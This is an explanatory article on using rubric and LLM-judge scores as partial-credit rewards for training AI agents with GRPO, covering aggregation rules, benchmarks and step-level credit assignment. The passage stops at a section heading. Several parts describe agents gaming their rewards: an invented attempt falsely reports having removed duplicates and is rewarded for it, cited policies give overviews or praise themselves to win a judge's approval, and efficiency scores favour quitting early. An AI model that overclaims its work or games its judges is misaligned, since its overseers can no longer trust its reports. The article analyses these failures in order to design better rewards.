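# Rubric and LLM-judge progress scores as partial credit for agent trajectories

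## What rubric progress scores are and why agents are trained on them

A rubric progress score measures how much of a task an AI agent has completed. Someone writes a list of criteria for the task, a language model checks the agent's work against each one, and a formula turns the verdicts into a single number, usually between 0 and 1. An agent that meets three of five equally weighted criteria scores 0.6. Researchers first used such scores to compare agents. Since 2025, they have also used the scores as training rewards, so that an agent gets part of the reward for unfinished work instead of none.

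An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps. It calls tools, runs code or edits files, reads the results, and chooses its next action. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's messages, its actions and whatever the environment returned. A rubric is the list of criteria, called a checklist if the criteria carry no weights, and the judge is the model that applies it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each criterion, the judge receives the task, the response and that criterion alone, and answers true or false. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight, though there are other ways to combine the verdicts.

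The simpler alternative is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 otherwise. It often comes from code that runs a test suite or inspects the database the agent was supposed to change, without a language model's judgment. *ARCO* (2026) reports that much work on multi-step agents uses binary task success as the only training signal. An advantage of test suites is that an agent cannot pass them by writing persuasively. But many tasks have no such check; no program can decide whether a market analysis is good, for example. Even where a check exists, a binary reward carries no information about the reasoning that led to a correct answer, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out. Long tasks add another difficulty, which is more about how training uses the reward than what the reward measures.

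### A running example

Take an invented task. An agent has a shop's sales records from two systems, and must reconcile them and write a weekly report that includes the completion rate, meaning the share of orders the shop fulfilled. The rubric has five criteria, each worth 0.2:

- **Rows loaded:** the agent loaded every row of both sets of records.
- **Duplicates removed:** no order appears twice in the reconciled data.
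- **Completion rate correct:** the reported figure matches the records.
- **Report complete:** the report has all the required sections.
- **Right format:** the agent saved the file in the format the task specifies.

The agent tries six times and never finishes. Two attempts load the data and then stall. Others get further, and the best two score 0.6 on the rubric. All six would score 0 under an outcome reward.

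### How group-relative training uses the score

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it attempt tasks, giving each attempt a reward, and making the behaviour behind the better rewards more likely. The model in training is called the policy. Most of the rubric work described here uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics problems. The older standard method, PPO, needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

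1. The policy makes a group of attempts at one task.
2. A judge, a program or a trained reward model gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each attempt: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero.

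In symbols, for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model, but it still gives each attempt only one advantage. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, points out that this number is applied to every token in the trajectory, so sensible and poor decisions receive the same credit. Some methods instead divide the credit among individual steps.

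If all six attempts score 0, the mean is also 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, and implementations treat this case as an advantage of 0.) The policy therefore learns nothing from six long attempts. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) notes that six successes also give advantages of 0, but that this does less harm because the policy already behaves as desired. Some versions of the algorithm discard both kinds of group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics, uses a variant called DAPO that keeps a group only if at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong.

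The harder a task is for the policy, the more often a group contains no success. If the policy succeeds once in fifty attempts, a group of six will contain no success 89% of the time. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, which lowers the figure to 27%, but generating 64 short answers to a mathematics problem takes far less compute than generating 64 agent trajectories. The outcome reward works well when a group does contain a success. One success among six gets an advantage of +2.24, and each failure gets −0.45. So the case for partial credit is strongest for tasks the policy almost never completes, and it weakens as the policy improves.

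With the progress scores in place of the zeros, the same six failures have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.163:

| Attempt | Criteria the judge marked as met | Outcome reward | Advantage | Progress score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rows loaded | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.22 |
| B | rows loaded | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.22 |
| C | rows loaded, duplicates removed | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
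| D | rows loaded, right format | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| E | rows loaded, duplicates removed, right format | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.22 |
| F | rows loaded, duplicates removed, right format | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.22 |

The update now makes the behaviour in E and F more likely and the behaviour in A and B less likely, even though none of the six has produced a correct report. C and D contribute nothing to the update because their scores equal the average.

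Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the scale of the partial credit cancels out when every attempt fails. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, adds at most 0.1 to the reward for checklist items and caps the total at 1, so that finished tasks still score higher than unfinished ones. Scaled down to match, the scores in the table become 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, but the advantages under the plain formula are still −1.22, 0 and +1.22. A small weight on partial credit therefore protects real successes in the groups that have some, but it doesn't shrink the update from a group of failures, where there is no success to outweigh a mistaken score. Partial credit also doesn't guarantee a training signal, since small models in that work still often produced groups in which all the rewards were equal.

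### A criterion won by a false claim

Suppose attempt E ran a script that found and deleted the duplicate orders. Attempt F never ran one, but its final message states that it removed all duplicates, and the judge marks the criterion as met based on that message. F's statement is an overclaim, which is a final report of work that the agent's trajectory shows it did not do. Both attempts score 0.6 and get +1.22, so the update makes F's false sentence more likely by the same multiplier as E's script.

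Nothing later in the process can separate E and F. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima et al., 2026) states that the optimizer receives only the weighted sum, with no separate signal for each criterion. Five yes-or-no criteria allow 32 patterns of verdicts, but with equal weights they produce only six possible scores. Even the full pattern would not separate E and F, because the judge's error in accepting the message gave them the same verdicts.

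The claim also lowers the advantages of other attempts, because advantages are relative to the group. If the judge had rejected the claim, F would have scored 0.4 and the group's mean would have been lower. E would have had the highest score, with an advantage of +1.70, and C, D and F would each have had +0.24. Because the judge accepted it, F's advantage rises from +0.24 to +1.22, E's falls by more than a quarter, and C and D lose the little reinforcement they would have had. If writing the sentence is easier for the policy than writing the script, the attempts that get credit for the criterion will increasingly contain the sentence instead of the script.

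An outcome reward based on a programmatic check would have given F a 0. That is better than rewarding the claim, but it would not have discouraged dishonesty if every other trajectory in the group also scored 0, because the honest failures and the dishonest one would have received the same advantage.

### From measuring progress to rewarding it

Researchers scored agents' partial progress before they used such scores as rewards, and at first they did so without a judge. In *AgentBoard*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled 1,013 test environments across nine kinds of task, including household chores in a text simulation, web browsing and spreadsheet work. They objected that a success rate treats a nearly finished attempt and a hopeless one as the same failure. They proposed a progress rate instead, which in most tasks is the share of subgoals reached. Putting a clean egg in the microwave,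 for example, has four subgoals: opening the fridge, taking out the egg, cleaning it at the sink and placing it in the microwave. An agent that has only opened the fridge scores 0.25. The rate records the best state so far, so an agent that later undoes its work keeps the credit. The researchers defined the subgoals by hand, and code matched them against the state of the environment.

The metric separated models whose success rates were all near zero. Llama2-13b completed 2.1% of tasks and Mistral-7b 3.9%, a gap too small to tell us much, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. To check the metric, four of the authors rated 60 trajectories per task without seeing the automatic score, and their ratings correlated with it at above 0.95 on every task. This is weaker evidence than independent ratings would be, because the raters helped design the metric. The agents were also not being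 trained to increase their progress scores.

Labelling subgoals by hand is slow, and Ma and colleagues thought the models of the time could not do it. Later work moved towards having a judge apply written criteria. For example, *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) keeps the progress rate but uses a language model to check each subgoal against a written grading note, which avoids the need for special evaluation code for every dataset.

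In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) graded agents requirement by requirement. They wrote 55 AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, many of which depended on earlier ones (a chart of results requires loaded data, for example), and ran three open-source coding agents built on GPT-4o. The two best agents met about 29% of the requirements, or around 44% ignoring unmet prerequisites. Each completed only one task, so an outcome reward would have been zero on the other 54.

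The paper's other contribution was a judge that is itself an agent and can find and open the relevant files. On OpenHands, one of the three systems, it agreed with the consensus of three human experts on about 90% of requirements. An ordinary language-model judge agreed on between 60% and 71%, depending on what information it was given. Most of the difference came from access to the work. With only the component that decides whether a requirement is satisfied, the agent judge's agreement was 65%. Adding a map of the project and the ability to locate and read the relevant files raised it to 90%. Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can be misleadingly high when most requirements fail. On the weakest system, the ordinary judge reached 84% because so many of the right answers were "no". The human standard was itself uneven, since pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of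 requirements before debating them to reach a consensus. The automatic judge cost about $31, against an estimated $1,300 for the experts, which could make it practical to grade thousands of attempts during training. Zhuge and colleagues suggested this as future work but did not test it.

The training experiments came in 2025 and grew out of separate work on single written answers. Wolfe writes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that rubrics had no single inventor. Prompts for language-model judges became more detailed, tailored first to each domain and then to each question, until they were rubrics.

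Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 user instructions. A large model wrote each checklist by looking at several answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail, as yes-or-no questions with importance weights. A judge then scored each answer on each question from 0 to 100, averaging 25 samples. If a short program could check the question, such as whether the text contains the letter R three times, its result was included in the average. Instead of GRPO, the researchers trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and used the checklist scores to decide which answer in each pair was better.

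This was the only method in the comparison that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests whether an answer satisfies every constraint in an instruction, the average rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. On InFoBench, the share of requirements met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. The gains were modest, and training on an off-the-shelf reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) did clearly better on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. In initial experiments, the trained models sometimes gave a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers read this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They responded by adding one universal item to every checklist, at full weight, requiring the response to address the request directly.

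Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubric scores directly as rewards in GRPO. OpenAI models worked from reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Each item was labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the judge assessed each item separately and a formula added up the weights. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

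The single rating worked better. Compared with a policy trained on the same kind of rating without a rubric, the policy trained with the rubric scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The 7% gain may be stronger evidence because GPQA-Diamond is graded against an answer key. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so some of the 31% gain could reflect that model's biases as a judge.

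A second experiment helps show where the improvement comes from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. Plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each answer with a reference answer raised that to 31.7%, and rubrics written without a reference did about as well, at 32.0%. Rubrics written from a reference reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics by human experts. So a good part of the benefit comes from giving the judge expert knowledge, whether through a reference answer or a rubric, and the rubric format adds to it.

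Removing the pitfall items left the score unchanged at 37.2%. These items are absence criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding a fault, whereas a presence criterion requires the answer to contain something. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the generated pitfalls poorly predicted the policy's mistakes.

None of these policies called tools or worked with files, and Gunjal and colleagues list agentic tasks among the things still to test. Work in 2026 moved to such tasks. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trains coding agents on a combination of test results and a rubric score. Every trajectory that passes the tests outranks every one that fails, and the rubric ranks the failures by how far they got. *DRACO* assumes that training has no check of task success, so the whole reward comes from a judge's verdicts on the process. If that judge believed attempt F about the duplicates, there would be no test result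 to offset its verdict.

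## How criterion verdicts are added into one score

The judge returns five yes-or-no verdicts for each attempt at the shop report, but training needs one number. Four common ways to get it are the weighted fraction from the example above, an all-or-nothing rule, an average of those two, and a single rating that the judge gives after reading the whole rubric. The choice determines whether training reinforces or discourages a good but unfinished attempt.

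### The weighted fraction

Most rubric training uses a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies rewards for written answers, gives a version that allows penalties. Criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and a verdict $s_i$, which is 1 if the description fits the answer and 0 if not:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

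The clip turns any score below 0 into 0. Suppose the shop's rubric gains a sixth item, "the report gives a completion rate that the records contradict", with a weight of −2, while the others each have a weight of +1. If attempt E reported a wrong rate, its score would fall from 3/5 to 1/5, the same as attempt A's, which only loaded the rows. If A had also reported a wrong rate, its sum would be −1/5, which the clip would raise to 0, and further faults would not lower its score.

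Gunjal and colleagues instead phrased their pitfall items as absence criteria, such as "the response avoids misinformation", and gave them a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. With the sixth item rephrased like this, an agent that does nothing scores 2/7 instead of 0, because it has reported no false rate. This difference mostly doesn't matter in GRPO. The second score is the first one shifted and rescaled, and the advantage formula removes both changes, so the two versions train differently only because of the clip.

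The same cancellation limits the effect of weights. If the correct completion rate counts three times as much as each other criterion, attempts A to F score 1/7, 2/7 or 3/7, but their advantages don't change because none of them met that criterion. The extra weight has no effect until at least one attempt in the group gets the rate right.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats weights and aggregation as separate choices, so any set of weights can go with any rule for combining verdicts. It also discusses a softer fraction that replaces each verdict with the judge's probability that the criterion is met. Confident judges give probabilities of nearly 0 or 1, so in practice the result is close to the ordinary fraction.

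Under a weighted sum, each criterion that is met adds its full weight, however hard it was to meet and whatever happened on the others. Suppose the policy loads all the rows in 95% of attempts, uses the right format in 90%, includes every section in 60%, removes the duplicates in 50% and gets the completion rate right in 10%. If each criterion has a weight of 0.2, using the right format in 100% of attempts instead of 90% adds 0.02 to the expected score. Getting the completion rate right in 20% instead of 10% adds the same amount, although it is probably much harder to learn.

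### All-or-nothing, the hybrid and the overall rating

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the judge marks every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. It is an outcome reward that uses the rubric instead of a programmatic check. If the five criteria are met independently at the rates above, the policy meets all of them in 2.6% of its attempts. Perfecting the format raises that to 2.9%, while getting the completion rate right twice as often doubles it to 5.1%. So this rule mainly rewards improvement on whatever the policy does worst. But a group of six attempts would contain no success about 86% of the time.

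The hybrid is half the all-or-nothing reward plus half the fraction. Training code rescales the overall rating, here from a 1–10 scale to a 0–1 scale.

The table below compares the rules after replacing attempt F with a new attempt G that meets all five criteria. Each cell gives the score, with the advantage in brackets. The ratings are invented because they depend on the judge and can't be calculated from the verdicts.

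| Attempt | Criteria met | Fraction | All-or-nothing | Hybrid | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | rows | 0.2 (−0.97) | 0 (−0.45) | 0.1 (−0.69) | 0.11 (−0.85) |
| C | rows, duplicates | 0.4 (−0.24) | 0 (−0.45) | 0.2 (−0.37) | 0.33 (−0.12) |
| D | rows, format | 0.4 (−0.24) | 0 (−0.45) | 0.2 (−0.37) | 0.22 (−0.49) |
| E | rows, duplicates, format | 0.6 (+0.49) | 0 (−0.45) | 0.3 (−0.05) | 0.44 (+0.24) |
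| G | all five | 1 (+1.94) | 1 (+2.24) | 1 (+2.18) | 1 (+2.06) |

All four rules put G well ahead, but they treat E differently. The fraction still reinforces E's unfinished report even though the group now contains a finished one. The all-or-nothing rule discourages E as strongly as it discourages A, and the hybrid barely reinforces or discourages E. Without G, the hybrid scores would be the fractions scaled down, so both rules would give the same advantages. The hybrid therefore works like partial credit when every attempt fails and more like an outcome reward once one succeeds.

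The overall rating can also separate C from D. A judge might reasonably give more weight to removing duplicates than to the file format, and nobody has to choose the weights in advance. However, a rating of 4 doesn't show which criteria failed. Gunjal and colleagues trained better policies with a single rating than with a weighted sum, and wrote that fixed weights are more controllable but "can be brittle". *Judging the Judges* (2026) keeps the single rating and tries to make it less arbitrary. Two judge models rate each answer from 1 to 5. The method computes an expected rating from the probabilities each model assigns to the possible ratings, and gives more weight to the more confident judge.

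Other rules check essential criteria before adding up the verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an essential criterion fails, so meeting non-essential criteria cannot make up for it. This can remove the partial credit an agent needs. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks for computer-use agents, found that a similar rule often gave zero to attempts that had made real progress, and adopted a looser one. If a correct completion rate were an essential criterion in the shop task, attempts A to F would all score zero again.

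For grading finished work, the rule for combining verdicts may matter less than the criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria fixed and compared flat and hierarchical ways of combining weighted verdicts. None was consistently more accurate. However, the paper did not compare them with an all-or-nothing rule, and it tested evaluation, where the work being scored does not change in response to the score.

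### One model trained with three of the rules

The most direct training comparison concerns single replies, not agents. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, introduced a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with rubrics by human experts, and a training method called RIFL. They trained Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, and used a fine-tuned copy of it as the judge. (They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against cut-off replies and one against the self-praise that had misled the judge in early runs.) A different model, o3-mini, scored the final test, in which a reply counts only if it meets every criterion. The table gives the percentage of replies that did:

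| Training reward | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Printed average | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 52.8 |
| Fraction | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 |

He, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that a stricter reward works better, and their printed averages fit that conclusion, with the all-or-nothing reward first, the hybrid second and the fraction last. But the hybrid's printed average is 55.7, while its three scores average 52.8, which would put it last. Weighting the categories by size gives 52.7, so it doesn't explain the gap. The printed average is identical to the hybrid's single-turn score, so it may be a copying error, although one of the three scores could be wrong instead. They kept both the row and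 the conclusion when they published the paper at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

All-or-nothing has the highest average either way. The order of the other two is unresolved, so it is also unclear whether each step towards strictness helps. All-or-nothing's 4.5-point lead over the fraction depends partly on how the categories are weighted. The fraction scored 8 points higher than all-or-nothing in the multi-turn category, which is the largest, with 736 of the 1,645 conversations. Counting every conversation equally shrinks the lead to about 2 points. The results also come from single runs, and the hybrid did worse on multi-turn conversations than either of the rewards it combines, which is odd unless runs vary a good deal.

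He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward focuses the model on meeting every criterion. The benchmark also counts only replies that meet every criterion, so the comparison favours this reward. The setting also had little need for partial credit, judging by the benchmark, where the starting model already met every criterion in about half of its replies. At that rate, a group of eight replies to a typical prompt would almost always contain both successes and failures. A policy that finishes one long task in fifty would usually fail all eight attempts.

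### Judging a whole trajectory one criterion at a time

For agents, the evidence on per-criterion scoring comes mostly from benchmarks. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) built 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip across several sites, and ran agents on the live internet. Each task has 3 to 12 criteria, about six on average. The judge decides each criterion separately, given the agent's complete list of actions and every screenshot in order. Its instructions require visible evidence. For example, a search filter counts only if the screenshots show that it took effect. A criterion the agent missed because a site blocked it counts as failed. The judge reads a typical trajectory about six times, which may be why it is a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

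Human annotators checked 120 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.6. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.79 on individual criteria and 0.85 on whether a whole task had met every criterion. An existing judge that gives one pass-or-fail verdict on the trajectory reached only 0.51. Part of that gap could come from the rubric rather than from splitting up the judgment, because the annotators rated the rubric's criteria and the existing judge gave its verdict without them. So the result doesn't contradict Gunjal and colleagues, whose judge gave one rating but was given the rubric.

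*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same judging method to 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer, with 17 web applications containing one fictional user's emails, orders and bank records. Its criteria have unequal weights that add up to 1. The paper reports both the weighted fraction and the perfect rate, which is the share of tasks on which every criterion was met. The two can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean score of 81.8% and a perfect rate of 55.4%, while the open-weight Qwen 3.5 35B had 42.5% and 7.6%.

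### Score per step

Both benchmarks also report trajectory efficiency, which divides the fraction $s_i$ on each task by the number of steps $n_i$ and averages over the $N$ tasks:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n_i}$$

Measuring efficiency is sensible, because Opus 4.6 takes about half an hour over 100 steps in Odysseys and few users would want to wait that long. But dividing score by steps favours stopping early. An agent that scores 0.5 in 10 steps has an efficiency of 0.05. If it takes 30 more steps to complete the task, its efficiency falls to 0.025, because those steps add only about 0.017 each on average. Continuing raises efficiency only if the remaining steps add more to the score, on average, than the steps so far.

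This affects the published rankings. In Odysseys, GPT-5.4 mini finished 10.5% of tasks perfectly and Opus 4.6 finished 44.5%, yet GPT-5.4 mini had the higher efficiency, completing 1.12% of the rubric per step against 1.06%. When Jang and colleagues doubled the limit from 100 to 200 steps, Opus's perfect rate rose to 76.5%, but its efficiency rose only to 1.08%. In MyPCBench, GPT-5.4 mini had higher efficiency than GPT-5.5, 1.65% to 1.45%, but a lower perfect rate, 19.0% to 29.3%. Opus came first on both measures in that benchmark. Efficiency also depends on what counts as a step. Odysseys counts calls to the model, and GPT-5.4 packed about two actions into each call while Opus made one at a time.

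The ratio does little harm as one column in a table that also shows the perfect rate. Neither team trained an agent on it, and using it as a reward would reinforce quitting after the easy part of a task.

### The BlueLM-GUI reward

One published training reward has a step count in the denominator. Ye, Han and colleagues (2026), in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, trained an agent for the phone maker vivo that operates apps on real phones. A judge works out how many subgoals the task requires, $N_{\text{nec}}$, and how many of them the agent reached, $N_{\text{done}}$. With $T$ steps in the trajectory, the reward is half progress and half quality:

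$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

Suppose a task has four necessary subgoals. An agent that reaches all four in 16 steps earns 0.5 for progress and 0.125 for quality, for a total of 0.625. An agent that reaches two and stops after 4 steps earns 0.25 for progress and 0.5 for quality, for a total of 0.75. A complete run would have to take fewer than 8 steps to score higher than that. The formula as printed also has no cap, so an agent that stopped after one step without reaching any subgoal would earn 2.

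The software may well compute something else. The report describes the quality term as the share of the agent's steps that were needed, which cannot exceed 1. If two of the four steps were needed for the agent that stops early, it earns 0.5, less than the 0.625 for finishing. Under that reading, the incentive to stop early is weaker but still exists, because an agent that reaches two easy subgoals in two steps and quits would still get 0.75.

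Training also had several safeguards. The judge rates every action as necessary (+1), harmless but useless (0) or harmful (−1), and these ratings add a second term to the advantage. Ending the task counts as an action, so a judge that recognised a premature ending could mark it −1. In a four-step trajectory with three good actions and a bad ending, the second term is −1.73 at the ending, enough to cancel a fairly high trajectory advantage at that step. Ye and colleagues also discarded groups with too many or too few successes, replayed earlier successes when sampling failed, penalised drift from the starting model, and limited each attempt to 20 steps. The step limit restricts the length of detours but doesn't prevent the agent from stopping early.

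The printed formula can reward stopping early, but the results give no sign that this agent learned to do so. Training on live phones raised its success rate from 74.9% to 82.0% on the team's basic benchmark. The team's evaluation gives no partial credit, on the grounds that a mostly completed task is worth nothing to a phone's user. However, the team's report includes no run without the quality term and no count of premature endings.

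The same report has a rare comparison of judging methods in agent training. At first the judge gave one overall verdict on whether the task was complete, and its rules let a trajectory pass if it met any one of several conditions. Ye and colleagues replaced this with separate conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot, and required all of them to hold. They also had the judge score every trajectory five times. The trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%, or about seven more tasks on a benchmark of 150. Because several things changed at once, the gain can't be attributed to the separate conditions alone.

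### When partial credit should help and when it should hurt

Partial credit matters a good deal on some agent tasks because full success is rare. Qwen 3.5 35B has a perfect rate of 7.6% in MyPCBench. With an all-or-nothing reward, at least 53% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success at that rate. The true share would be higher, because successes cluster on the easier tasks. None of the six models that Jang and colleagues tested finished more than 36% of the tasks that involve seven or more applications, and three finished none. Qwen's mean score of 42.5% suggests that its failures would often differ in score, which training could use. This is an inference from benchmark scores, since nobody trained the model on these tasks.

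Partial credit will probably hurt training when easy criteria dominate the rubric, because a policy can then gain more from meeting them than from attempting the hard one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions with the weighted sum as its reward. The model's score on each question's own rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before training, the researchers edited 300 of the model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

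The same researchers recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness by keeping the criteria but replacing the weighted sum with a single overall rating, which suggests that the sum caused part of the loss. A language model, not clinicians, did the grading. The damage was also not universal, since judges without a rubric preferred the policy trained on the weighted sum to the original model in writing and dialogue.

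Noisy verdicts are the other danger. Suppose six attempts at the shop report all meet the same three of five criteria, but the judge wrongly accepts a fourth for one of them. That attempt scores 0.8 and the others score 0.6, so it gets an advantage of +2.24, the same as a single real success among six would get from an outcome reward. The hybrid gives it the same advantage. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the mistake has no effect because meeting four of five criteria still scores 0. He and colleagues suspected that this kind of noise partly explained the fraction's weaker result.

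Strict rules are more vulnerable to false rejections. If the judge wrongly rejects each criterion 5% of the time, a perfect report loses its whole all-or-nothing reward in about 23% of cases, while the fraction of criteria it is credited with meeting falls by only 0.05 on average. False acceptances therefore do more damage to partial credit than to an all-or-nothing reward while the policy is mostly failing. Once the policy has begun to succeed, false rejections do more damage to the all-or-nothing reward.

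## How a trajectory's score is divided among its steps

Attempt E at the shop report has an advantage of +1.22. Suppose E loaded the rows, listed the same folder four times for no reason, ran the script that deleted the duplicates, and saved the file. Under plain GRPO, the folder listings get the same +1.22 as the script. Attempt B loaded the rows correctly and then stalled, so its loading code gets −1.22. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve the reward.

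Some of these mistakes cancel out. All six attempts load the rows and their advantages add up to 0, so if they use similar code, the update has little net effect on that code. But if only E lists folders, nothing cancels the update's effect on those steps. Over enough attempts, useless steps should turn up about as often in bad runs as in good ones, so their effects should average out. However, generating agent trajectories takes a lot of compute, and in a longer trajectory more steps share each advantage.

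For the experiments in this section, researchers trained agents that use tools and published the reward formulas. These experiments are therefore more direct evidence than benchmark scores or experiments on single written answers.

### From verdicts to step advantages

*DRACO*, from September 2026, uses a judge both to score each trajectory and to say which steps earned the score. The policy makes six attempts at a task. The judge proposes criteria from the task description alone, then reads each attempt and proposes more, aimed at things that attempt got wrong. It merges the proposals into one set for the group, and marks each attempt on each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable. A further call lists the steps responsible for each verdict. Training drops any criterion that no attempt failed. If an attempt has $p$ passes and $f$ failures on the rest, its reward is

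$$R = \frac{p - f}{p + f}$$

Three passes and two failures give 0.2. When every criterion applies to every attempt, this score produces the same advantages as the fraction of criteria met. The two scores differ when some criteria don't apply. An attempt that never opens a list of payments can't fail a criterion about reading every page of it, so an agent can sometimes avoid failures by doing less. The judge's instructions limit this by requiring "failed" rather than "not applicable" when the judge is unsure. Only 1.9% of its verdicts on the task-specific criteria were "not applicable".

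The usual GRPO formula turns the rewards into one advantage $A$ per attempt. The method then divides $A$ among the steps, where a step is one turn in which the agent writes a block of code:

1. The quality of step $j$ is the share of passes among the verdicts that the judge traced to it: $Q_j = p_j/(p_j + f_j)$. A step that the judge never cited gets the average quality of the cited steps.
2. The weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if the attempt's advantage is zero or positive, and $1 - Q_j$ if it is negative.
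3. If step $j$ has $n_j$ tokens and all the steps together have $N$, every token in step $j$ gets the advantage

$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

Take an attempt with an advantage of 1 and three steps of 100, 300 and 100 tokens. The first step is good, the second is mixed and the third is bad:

| Step | Tokens | Quality | Weight | Advantage per token | Step total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
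| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 333 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 167 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 500 | | | | 500 |

Plain GRPO would have given all 500 tokens an advantage of 1, for the same total of 500. The method redistributes reinforcement within the attempt without adding any. If the attempt's advantage had been −1, the weights would have been 0, 0.5 and 1, and the three steps would have received 0, −0.56 and −3.33 per token. So a good step in a bad attempt isn't penalized. However, the method can't give a bad step in a good attempt an advantage below 0, because a step's advantage never has the opposite sign to the attempt's.

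Dividing by $n_j$ stops longer steps from getting a larger share of the credit. Under plain GRPO, padding step 1 from 100 to 200 tokens would raise its share of the attempt's total from 20% to 33%. Here its share stays at two thirds, and each of its tokens gets 2 instead of 3.33. The step's total still rises from 333 to 400 because $N$ includes the padding, although *DRACO* concludes that padding cannot increase a step's total reinforcement. Every other step's total rises in the same proportion, so padding one step gives it no advantage over the others.

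Cutting work into more steps changes the shares. If the agent did the work of step 1 in two steps, each with a quality of 1, together they would get 80% of the total instead of 67%. The paper argues that the environment fixes the boundaries between steps. But the agent decides how much code to put in each block, so training could in principle favour many small blocks over a few large ones. The average number of turns on the main test set fell from 18.7 before training to 14.7 after it, so there is no sign that this happened.

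The quality scores rest on little evidence. The median step had one citation, so its quality was usually 0 or 1 depending on a single verdict. In one logged attempt with seven steps, the first two had the top quality because the judge had passed one broad criterion and cited six of the seven steps for it. That attempt failed three of its five criteria but still had a positive advantage because the rest of its group did worse. The researchers didn't check whether the right steps received credit. They note that a policy can improve even when the wrong steps receive it.

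### What step credit added on AppWorld

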